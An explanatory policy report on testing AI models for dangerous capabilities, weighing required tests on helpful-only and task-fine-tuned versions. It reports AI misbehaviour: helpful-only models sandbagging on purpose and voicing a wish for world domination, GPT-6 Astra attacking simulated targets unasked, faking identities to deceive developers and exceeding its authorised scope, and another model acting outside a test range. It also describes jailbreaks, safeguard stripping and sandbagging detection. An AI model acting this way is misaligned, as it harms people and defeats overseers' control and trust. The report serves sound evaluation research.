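# Fine-tuning and helpful-only models in dangerous-capability testing: should they be required?

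## What dangerous-capability tests measure and why the tested version matters

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, chiefly on biological and chemical weapons and on cyberattacks, and outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own. The results influence whether a company releases the model, to whom, and with what protections. But companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests, and most scoring schemes count a refusal as a wrong answer, so the result depends on which version of the model is tested. People disagree about whether developers alone should choose that version.

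In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an introduction published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno describes dangerous-capability tests as measuring what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. Alignment tests instead measure whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended. A perfectly obedient model can still be dangerous in the hands of a malicious user.

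The actor matters because people start with different skills and resources. A well-equipped laboratory may lack one piece of know-how, while a novice lacks nearly everything, including materials that no model can supply. Musheno cites two results that show how much a test can differ from the harm it is meant to assess. In one study, non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. Those models are more than a year old, so the trial is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that tests of written answers measure one of several obstacles. Policymakers often ask about marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing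 models and tools already make possible.

### From a score to a release decision

Companies connect scores to decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous skill at which a developer's policy requires it to strengthen safeguards or withhold release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model and during development of a Critical one. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to The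 Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Nobody can safely test for such outcomes directly, so OpenAI uses indirect tests. It starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or expert attempts to get harmful help from the model. Leadership makes the final decision. If the automated scores stay below the preset levels, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. Testing can therefore end at the first step even if the scores were low for some other reason.

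Companies sometimes take precautions because they cannot rule out that a model is dangerous. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In November it rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Several developers had already added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not exclude that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Such precautions depend on test results strong enough to raise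 the doubt.

### Where the safeguards sit

A model can hold hazardous knowledge and still score badly on a test if its training has taught it to refuse. Language models are built around weights, a very large set of numbers that set the strength of the connections between a model's processing units. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well across a vast amount of writing, which gives it most of its general knowledge. All later training is called post-training. One post-training method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate examples of good responses. Another, reinforcement learning, scores the model's own answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training also adds skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and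 from extra computation at the time of use. A tester who used the pre-trained model to avoid refusals would lose those gains.

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Like the rest of post-training, it changes the model's weights. Service-level safeguards are the filters, classifiers and account controls that a company runs on its own computers around a hosted model. OpenAI, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes layering several kinds of protection so that if one fails, others may still prevent the harm. The difference matters for testing because weights that leave the company keep their safety training but lose the service-level safeguards, and whoever holds the weights can try to remove the safety training through further training.

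The released model is the one users receive, with its safety training in place. A helpful-only model is a version of the same model that follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. Developers often teach helpfulness and refusal together, so they may have no version from before the safety training and need to make a helpful-only model specially.

### What refusals do to a score

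If refusals are unrelated to the difficulty of the questions, the effect on a test is simple arithmetic:

observed score = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy when answering

A hypothetical model takes a test of 100 questions. It refuses 60, answers 40, and gets 28 of those right. Its score is 28%, although it was right on 70% of the questions it answered. If the developer had set its warning threshold at 50%, the released model would fall well below it, but the same model without refusals would score 70% if it were equally accurate on the remaining questions. Refusals can also make comparisons between models misleading. A weaker model that refused only 10% of the questions and got 40% of the rest right would score 36% and look more dangerous.

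Testers cannot reliably correct for refusals by dividing the score by the share of questions answered. Dividing 28% by 0.4 gives 70%, but this assumes that the refused questions were as hard as the answered ones. There is little reason to expect that, because safety training teaches models to refuse the questions that look most hazardous, and these may well differ in difficulty from the rest. If the illustrative model would have got half of the refused questions right, its full score would be 58%, and if it would have got nine in ten right, the score would be 82%. Without any assumption about the refused questions, the full score could be anywhere from 28% to 88%. Testing a version that answers the questions narrows that range, which no calculation on the released model's results can do.

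Models with similar knowledge can differ widely in how often they comply with dangerous requests, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) showed with models from 2024 in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. To estimate what the models knew, they used about 400 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry, which the models almost never refused. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both reached 70–75% accuracy. To measure compliance, they had a model rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that an automated classifier marked as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these requests, whereas o1 complied with 10–15%. The sample is small and the models are long superseded.

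Both kinds of score are useful. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which compares ways to test how persuasive models are, distinguishes between counting a refusal as zero, which describes the model as deployed, and excluding refusals, which describes the model when it does the task. Persuasion testing has no common protocol for choosing between them. Bowen and colleagues want companies to report results both with and without safeguards, because both matter when deciding how to release a model. They argue that a model with dangerous knowledge and reliable refusals may be fit for a restricted hosted service, but that publishing its weights would clearly be unsafe.

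### Elicitation and the attacker it should match

A model that never refuses may still perform below its best on a test. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. Testers can allow more computation per answer, write better prompts, supply tools such as a code editor, or add scaffolding, which is software that lets a model work through a long task in steps. They can also allow several attempts. OpenAI's cyber results for GPT-5 included scores based on 12 tries at a challenge, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers and found reported elicitation methods for three of them.

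Testers can also fine-tune a model, which means training the finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or tasks. Task-specific fine-tuning uses the kind of task the evaluation measures, to raise the model's performance on it. This goes further than removing refusals because it may also improve the model's performance on questions it already answers.

How hard testers should try to draw out a model's capabilities depends on whose misuse they are concerned about. Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commit to at least matching the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors. OpenAI aims to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract, using a version with a "negligible" rate of refusals. It treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because prompting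 methods and scaffolds keep improving. METR, an organisation that tests how well models work autonomously, has published research on the safety margin that evaluators might add for such improvements.

Elicitation can also fail because of sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on a test, either as its own strategy or because someone trained it to. A helpful-only model can sandbag too, so a lack of refusals doesn't prove that a test has captured everything the model can do.

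### Four ways to get more than the released model offers

The case for testing other versions is that someone might obtain more than the released model gives an ordinary user. Bowen and colleagues describe the main ways this could happen.

An attacker can get around refusals in a hosted service without changing the model's weights, by finding requests that the safeguards miss. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. That figure appears alongside results on prompt injection, in which attackers plant instructions in material a model processes, so it is only a rough guide to how often requests for help with weapons would succeed.

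Some companies also sell hosted fine-tuning, in which a customer supplies examples and the company trains a private copy of the model on them without handing over the weights. The company can screen the examples, but Bowen and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers easily got past this screening. Bowen's team also found that Google's cloud service at that time let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 models without restrictions on the training data.

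Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without any of the company's service-level safeguards and fine-tune it without supervision. The thief may still have to remove the model's refusals, unless the stolen version is a helpful-only model kept for research, which has none.

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's parameters without having to steal them, and the developer cannot recall them. OpenAI therefore lists fine-tuning as a step in its evaluations of models whose weights it will release. In 2025 it applied what it calls malicious fine-tuning (MFT) to its open-weight gpt-oss models, imitating an attacker who removes refusals and maximises a hazardous skill.

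| Route | Safeguards still in the way | Versions worth testing |
|---|---|---|
| Getting round refusals in a hosted service | Safety training and service-level safeguards | The released model with all safeguards running; a helpful-only model, to show what a complete bypass would yield |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Screening of training data, and any filters on later use | The released model after fine-tuning within the limits of the service, including task-specific fine-tuning |
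| Stolen weights | Safety training, if the stolen version has any | A helpful-only model; a version after task-specific fine-tuning |
| Published weights | Safety training, for as long as it withstands modification | A helpful-only model; a version after task-specific fine-tuning; the released model after attempts to strip its safeguards |

Testing a model with published weights also requires more than a single score. The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model with them removed. Tamper resistance is how much further training or editing a safeguard inside the weights can withstand. A model with a large safety gap might have safeguards that take great effort to remove, or ones that can be removed almost immediately.

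### The proposed requirements

Three proposals would turn these tests from a developer's choice into an obligation:

1. Developers would have to run dangerous-capability evaluations on a helpful-only model, and not on the released model alone.
2. They would have to test a version after task-specific fine-tuning on the hazardous skill in question.
3. They would have to measure how easily further training restores skills that safeguards have blocked, above all before publishing a model's weights.

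Bowen and colleagues call for testing models without safeguards and for testing how easily attackers can circumvent those safeguards. In the post *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee makes the case for task-specific fine-tuning, arguing that companies otherwise underestimate the risks their models could pose.

One objection is that the tests require too much computing, expert time and security to protect the versions without safeguards. The other is that their results are misleading upper bounds, because a tester's specially trained model may do better than real attackers could manage, or worse than a more capable attacker would.

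## Helpful-only models and other versions with fewer safeguards

A rule requiring tests on a helpful-only model would have to define one, because companies have used loose terms for several kinds of model. According to Bowen and colleagues, in early 2025 Anthropic was reporting results for "low-refusal" versions of its Claude models without stating how often they refused. Meta said it ran some cyber tests "without guardrails", but the models in those tests kept refusing. Readers can't tell from either phrase whether a low score came from a lack of skill or from refusals.

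### What counts as a helpful-only model

A helpful-only model is suitable for a capability test only if it complies with harmful requests and has had enough post-training to be about as skilled as the released model. Without that training, its score is weak evidence of what someone could get from the released model with the refusals removed. Bowen and colleagues include both conditions in their definition of a "pre-mitigation" model, a term they took from OpenAI's 2024 report on its o1 model. Such a model refuses nothing and does about as well as the released version, or better, on uncontroversial subjects.

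"Helpful-only" and "pre-mitigation" describe much the same behaviour. But "pre-mitigation" also implies that the model existed before the developer added safeguards, which isn't true of some models.

Testers sometimes have to use other versions. The base model, which has had only pre-training, lacks the gains from post-training and is better at continuing text than at following instructions. It may also tend to refuse, even without being trained to. When researchers trained open base models to follow only harmless instructions, some of the resulting models often refused harmful requests. One likely reason is that pre-training text now contains many conversations in which chatbots refuse.

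An early checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saved partway through training. It may refuse less than the finished model, but it has also missed some of the training that made the finished model capable, so its score reflects the abilities of a weaker model.

Switching off the classifiers around a hosted model doesn't change its weights. Harmful requests then reach the model and its answers reach the tester, but the model can still refuse.

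People can also alter a released model's weights until it stops refusing. The result may behave like a helpful-only model, and a developer might make its own helpful-only version from the released model too. But a tester who imitates an attacker wants to know what the attacker would end up with, including any damage to the model's skills, while a tester who builds a helpful-only model wants those skills intact.

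| Version | How it differs from the released model | Why its score may be too low |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | It has had no post-training | It follows instructions poorly, lacks later gains and may still refuse |
| Early checkpoint | It has had only part of the training | It lacks later gains and may already have some refusal training |
| Pre-mitigation model | It dates from before the safeguards, if such a version exists | The developer may have improved the model afterwards |
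| Helpful-only model | Its training taught it to comply | Some refusals may remain, and making it may have cost some skill |
| Released model with classifiers off | The weights are the same, with fewer filters around them | The model's own refusals remain |
| Released model with refusals removed later | Someone has altered the weights | The alteration may have damaged skills or missed some refusals |

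### Why developers may have to make one

Suppose a company uses the same round of reinforcement learning to reward a model for writing correct code and for declining to write malware. The result is a capable model that refuses. Because each update moves the weights towards both goals, any earlier checkpoints the company saved are worse at both. It has no saved version that is as skilled as the final model but doesn't refuse, so it has to make one for the evaluation.

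To make a helpful-only model, the developer could repeat the post-training without the refusal training. This should produce a model much like the released one, but post-training is expensive and the new model may not be equally skilled. Alternatively, the developer could train the finished model further until it complies. This costs less and starts with the released model's skills, but some refusal behaviour may remain, and the extra training may change other behaviour.

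If a company makes its helpful-only version early so that testing can begin, and then keeps improving the main model, its evaluation will understate the capabilities of the model it releases. A requirement would need to specify how closely the two versions must match and whether late changes to the released model call for a new test.

### Checking that the version is fit for the test

A model labelled "helpful-only" may still refuse requests, as Meta's cyber tests showed. A developer can check by giving the model requests from the same field as the evaluation and counting how many it refuses. Requests from other fields are a poor substitute, because a model may answer questions about picking locks and still refuse ones about pathogens.

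Bowen's team measured compliance with 39 hazardous chemistry requests. If a helpful-only model refused none of them, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 requests without a refusal. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI aims for a "negligible" refusal rate, which would be more informative if it specified a maximum rate and a sample size.

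Long tasks need a stricter standard than single questions. An agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools) can refuse at any of them. If it had a 1% chance of refusing at each of 50 steps, and the chances were independent, it would get through the whole task without refusing only about 60% of the time:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

So a model that looks almost free of refusals on written questions could still lose many runs of a simulated cyberattack to them.

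The developer must also check that the helpful-only version is as capable as the released one. It can compare the two on general tests of science, mathematics and coding, where neither has reason to refuse. If the helpful-only version scores clearly lower, its score on the hazardous test is probably too low as well. Equal scores are reassuring but don't rule out damage to a narrow skill, so it helps to include questions close to the hazardous subject that the released model will still answer.

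The multiple-choice chemistry questions that Bowen's team used are well suited to testing whether removing refusals reduces a model's knowledge, since released models almost never refuse them. The team made helpful-only versions of Meta's Llama 3 models, which refused far less often and kept their accuracy on those questions. This is evidence that refusals can be removed without losing much knowledge. It is weaker evidence about long practical tasks, where a small loss of reliability can stop a model from finishing.

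Finally, someone has to read the failed runs to see why they failed. The model may have refused, tried and got the task wrong, given a vague answer that avoided the hazardous part, or run out of time. Only a genuine attempt that goes wrong is good evidence of inability. If reviewers find many refusals or evasions, the developer should repair the model and repeat the test before drawing conclusions from the score.

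Successful runs can also overstate a model's ability. The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software. Code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular's reviewers examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In some of those runs the remembered code gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported what the model had already found. A version that never refuses would have the same problem, because it would remember the software just as well.

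### How helpful-only training can go wrong

Researchers have examined five models of this kind: helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and two modified versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Most complied with almost all harmful requests, but the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused, and the helpful-only Opus 4.5 did so to some extent. An evaluator who assumed that "helpful-only" models never refuse would have counted some of those refusals as inability.

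One of the Qwen models and the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret about a harmful answer when the user later asked about it. This tendency doesn't affect the score in a single-question test, but it might lead a model to stop or change course in a long task where it reviews its own work as it goes. The researchers did not test whether this happens.

Some of the models also showed emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of behaviour leads to harmful behaviour elsewhere. One Qwen version suggested dangerous or criminal actions to users and expressed a wish for world domination. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 did much less of this, and the wishes it expressed were mostly for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Several of the models also endorsed users' delusions.

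To find out why, the researchers trained some models to comply with harmful requests and gave others the same amount of training on harmless material. Only the compliance training produced serious misalignment, so further training in itself was not the cause.

A model that doesn't refuse may still give bad answers. The researchers also asked Qwen models about topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. One ordinary model refused about 21% of the time and followed the party's line about 73% of the time. A version of that model modified to remove its refusals refused none of the questions, but followed the party's line in 96.5% of its answers. If a developer had trained a model to give wrong or incomplete answers on a hazardous subject, removing its refusals might also leave that training in place, and a tester who counted only refusals would miss it.

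Sandbagging is the most worrying of these problems for capability testing because it directly lowers the score. The researchers gave models simple arithmetic problems along with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal they had been given. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed on purpose much more often than the ordinary version, and in its written reasoning it put the goal ahead of accuracy. The ordinary version often recognised the setup as a test and dismissed it. The other helpful-only models in the group sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts, or less.

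This is weak evidence that real evaluations understate what helpful-only models can do, because evaluators don't normally give a model a reason to fail, and the model here was arguably being too obedient. But it does show that evaluators should not assume a helpful-only model behaves like the released model in every other respect.

The researchers then tried to build better versions by training models towards a consistent helpful-only character. This reduced the misalignment and the expressions of regret while keeping compliance high. The models still endorsed delusions, and the versions with the most thorough character training sandbagged significantly more, sometimes even without being given a goal. A method that makes a helpful-only model more coherent can therefore make it less reliable for measuring capability, so developers need to check both coherence and reliability.

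Much of this odd behaviour matters little if the model is answering chemistry questions in a closed test, but it matters more if the model is an agent with access to computers, because a helpful-only agent may take harmful actions that no one requested. Keeping such versions secure therefore takes more work.

### The proposal to report both results

Bowen and colleagues want companies to disclose results with and without safeguards, at least to governments, because the two measure different things. Results without safeguards approximate the worst that someone could do with full access to the model, while results with safeguards show only the minimum that attackers could get from the hosted service, since attackers keep finding new ways around refusals.

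Together, the two results would help a company decide how to release a model. If the model lacks dangerous skills and reliably refuses harmful requests, Bowen's team considers it probably safe to publish the weights. If it lacks the skills but refuses poorly, the company can still release it, but should improve its safeguards before a more capable model arrives. A model with dangerous skills and poor refusals needs stronger protection before any release. If a dangerous model refuses reliably, the team would allow a restricted hosted service, but would require highly reliable safeguards before customers could fine-tune the model.

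They illustrated this with four models from 2024. On the hazardous chemistry questions, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro about 45%. Claude and Gemini complied with openly hazardous requests about as rarely as o1 did, and much less often than GPT-4o. If 60% accuracy were unacceptable, o1 would be suitable only for a guarded service and GPT-4o would need better safeguards before any release, while Claude and Gemini might be safe even as open-weight models. If society could accept accuracy of up to 80%, all four would be acceptable, and GPT-4o's weak refusals would only be a warning for the future.

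The example shows how the two measurements could affect a decision, and how much still depends on where someone sets the threshold. Bowen's team had no access to versions of these four models without safeguards and relied on the multiple-choice questions instead, so the example does not test the proposal. Such questions can measure factual knowledge, but few tests of practical skill have a harmless-looking equivalent.

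Some people think one kind of test is enough because they see testing as a way to support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. On this view, once a company has shown either that the model lacks the dangerous skill even without safeguards or that the released model reliably refuses to use it, further testing would add nothing to the decision. Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations should also help companies and governments plan. For example, testing refusals on a harmless model gives early warning that the safeguards may fail on a dangerous one.

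That reply is a better argument for good practice than for a legal duty, at least where a model plainly lacks the skill. But evidence that a helpful-only model can't do something makes a stronger safety case than evidence that the released model refuses, because it still counts if an attacker gets past the refusals or steals the weights. Fine-tuning might still add the missing skill, though. If regulators required only one of the tests, the helpful-only test would cover more of the ways a model could be misused.

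Bowen's team recognises that companies may not want to publish detailed results on weapons. It asks them to state publicly, at a minimum, whether the model crossed each capability threshold, and to send the methods and scores confidentially to government institutes. It also wants those institutes to have access to the versions without safeguards. The proposal mainly concerns misuse, and the team accepts that capability tests may reveal little about a model that deliberately deceives its evaluators.

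### What developers have reported

The companies' reports in early 2025 varied widely. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI's was the most complete, with results for o1 before and after safeguards, including on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic used low-refusal versions of its models for tests on these weapons and said whether they had crossed its thresholds, but it didn't report how the released models did. Google tested only the safeguarded versions of Gemini 1.5. It said they refused more often than earlier models but didn't give a rate.

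Meta published one sentence on its chemical and biological weapons tests of Llama 3.1, saying it had found no meaningful help to malicious actors. Meta didn't say which version it had tested. DeepSeek and Alibaba reported no dangerous-capability evaluations for the models in the survey, which did not cover xAI. Outside evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly tested the released versions, possibly because they had no access to others.

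These findings describe practice in March 2025, and some of it has changed. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for low-refusal versions in its capability tests. Anthropic's more recent models have helpful-only versions, as the study of Sonnet and Opus shows. AISI has since tested OpenAI's models with some safeguards switched off. None of this establishes which version a company uses in each risk area. For example, a company could test a helpful-only model for biology, the released model for cyberattacks, and an early checkpoint for something else.

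Readers can interpret a score only if the company's system card, the report that accompanies a new model, identifies the version that produced each result. The card would also need to include that version's refusal rate on the test, the number of failures that were refusals, and a comparison of its general performance with the released model's. Companies could publish this information without revealing hazardous questions or answers, so secrecy is a weak reason to leave it out.

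### A model that refused nothing and one that refused too much

A helpful-only version makes a difference when a model would otherwise refuse the test tasks, as a 2026 comparison shows. SaferAI, an AI safety non-profit, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

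The released GLM-5.2 was therefore suitable for measuring capability on these tasks, and a helpful-only version would have added little. The cyber test produced no usable measurement for Claude Opus 4.7. If SaferAI had counted refusals as wrong answers, Claude would have looked incapable and GLM-5.2 dangerous. SaferAI instead put GLM-5.2 a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Government testers also place GLM-5.2 close behind the leading closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities resembled those of Claude Opus 4.6, which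 Anthropic had released four months earlier. If refusals lower the closed models' scores, comparisons like these will make open models seem to have caught up more than they have.

The contrast suggests that a requirement should specify how the tested version must behave and let the developer decide how to achieve that. Z.ai could then use its released model, provided it checked that refusals were close to zero on the relevant tests. Anthropic would have to use another version. A rule that every developer must build a separate helpful-only model would make Z.ai build one that provided almost no extra information about refusals.

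But a model that refuses nothing on one set of tasks may refuse on others. Irregular ran the official release of GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks and saw no refusals, Help Net Security reports. The model completed three of the scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Anthropic, however, found safety refusals when it examined the same model. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers could weaken these refusals while the model still performed most of its normal tasks. Developers would need to measure refusals separately for each test, even for a model with a reputation for complying.

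Refusals also don't remove the need to measure a hosted model's capabilities. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The research group FAR.AI discovered hundreds that worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, and Grok 4.5, from xAI, according to The Next Web. A company can fix a hosted model once it learns of a jailbreak, but until then attackers may have access to capabilities that a test of the refusing model didn't measure.

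### Tests with the classifiers switched off

AISI now runs some of its cyber tests without the developer's classifiers. In one 2026 exercise, it put seven models through 122 runs on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. AISI allowed internet access to resemble the conditions of a capable human attacker, and switched off the classifiers "to measure underlying capability", in OpenAI's words. During these runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions outside the range without AISI's authorisation, so such tests need strong containment.

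AISI also switched off the cyber classifiers when it tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The test, run entirely in simulation, examined whether the model would attack targets without permission. GPT-6 Astra completed a software supply chain attack, inserting harmful code into software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none.

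GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission before it attacked, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets.

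Disabling the classifiers removed a service-level safeguard but left any safety training in the weights intact, so this was not a test of a helpful-only model. The purpose also differed. In a helpful-only test, the evaluator asks the model to do a harmful task to see whether it can. Here AISI was studying what the model would do, and nobody had asked it for the attacks.

A helpful-only version would have been the wrong choice for that question. The helpful-only models in the earlier study kept helping with harmful requests even under standing instructions to refuse them. If such a model ignored the limits of a test, an evaluator couldn't tell whether the released model would do the same. A requirement to test helpful-only versions should therefore apply only to tests of what a model can do, and tests of what it tends to do should use the released model.

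The 29.2% figure also combines willingness with skill:

completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

GPT-6 Astra could have reached that figure by attempting an attack in about 30% of runs and nearly always succeeding, or by attempting one in 90% of runs and succeeding in about a third of those attempts. Its rate was higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, perhaps because it is more inclined to attack, better at completing attacks, or both.

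This may help explain why OpenAI reached a more favourable conclusion about GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. In its system card, OpenAI describes the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Everyday coding offers fewer chances to attack other systems than a security test does, so both results could be right. AISI also warns that GPT-6 Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs that it was in a simulation.

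A later AISI test was much closer to a pure measure of capability. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted attack route, and told the models to take control of part of it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in every run it finished, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

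Help Net Security says the models' safeguards were disabled, and Engadget says they lacked the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks. Either description would fit a model with its classifiers off, a helpful-only model, or something in between. Which of these was tested hardly matters for the two models that succeeded, since refusals didn't stop them, but it matters for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose failures are good evidence of inability only if it made a full attempt.

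Tests of models without safeguards still have other sources of error. AISI regards the Zero Energy results as a minimum, because better scaffolding, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve them. But the test was easier than a real attack in other ways, because no human defenders were watching the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the router's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

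## Task-specific fine-tuning: revealing a skill or teaching one

A helpful-only model will attempt the hazardous tasks in an evaluation, but it may do them worse than it could with practice. Task-specific fine-tuning provides that practice, and it can raise a model's score even if the model has never refused a task.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of training on models that another team had trained to underperform on certain tests. Training them to comply with harmful requests cut their refusals to almost nothing, but most of their scores fell. Training them on a single correct solution to a task from the test restored their full performance.

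### How a tester carries it out

The tester first chooses a skill narrow enough to score, such as finding a flaw in a program, and decides how to mark the answers. With 200 suitable tasks, the tester might put 120 in a training set, 40 in a validation set for checking progress, and 40 in a held-out set used only for the final test. Tasks that share a solution have to go into the same set, or the model can reuse an answer from training in the test.

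Supervised fine-tuning requires worked solutions from a person or another model that can already do the task well. Reinforcement learning requires only a reliable way to grade the model's own attempts, but some of those attempts have to succeed.

The tester periodically scores the model on the validation set during training. The score usually rises at first, then levels off or falls as the model starts to memorise its training tasks. The tester keeps the version from before the decline, which is known as early stopping, and runs it once on the held-out set. The tester also runs the original model on the held-out set, with the same tools and number of attempts, and the difference between the two scores is the gain from fine-tuning. With only 40 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points, so a rise from 50% to 60% would be weak evidence that fine-tuning had improved the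 model.

Testers who skip the separate validation set get scores that are too high. Taylor's team trained each model for many rounds and kept the version that gained most on the evaluation itself, which selects for luck as well as skill. This was a reasonable way to spot hidden ability but would be a poor way to estimate how much ability a model has. Their tic-tac-toe results show a worse problem. After training on one winning game, most of the models won nearly every time, because the computer opponent always replied in the same way, so the models could repeat the winning moves. A held-out set with a different opponent would have exposed this.

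### What separates revealing from teaching

If a model scores higher after fine-tuning, it may already have had the skill, or it may have learned it from the training. We can't tell which from the score before fine-tuning, because a model with a hidden skill and a model without the skill can both score no better than guessing.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers a working definition in which a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't itself provide the capability. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. Training examples raise the same difficulty, since a handful may only bring out a skill the model already has, while several thousand may teach it the skill.

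The difference matters because hints are cheap. If a dangerous skill is latent, someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring it out. If an attacker has to teach it, the barrier is higher and easier to predict. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model takes from its training examples. They start from the model's surprise at a correct answer, counted in bits. A model guessing blindly among four options has 2 bits of surprise, and one that is almost certain of the right option has close to none. The information absorbed in training is then:

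absorbed information = sum over all training examples of (surprise at the example just before training on it − the finished model's average surprise at new examples)

Two hypothetical models each train on 1,000 four-option questions and finish with an average surprise of 0.2 bits. The first drops to that level after five examples, so it has absorbed about 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. The second improves steadily over the whole set, averaging 0.9 bits above its final level, and absorbs about 900 bits. Although their final scores are the same, the first model was mostly showing what it already knew, while the second was mostly learning. If the answers are random, the measure is near zero however long the training lasts, because nothing the model memorises helps it with new questions.

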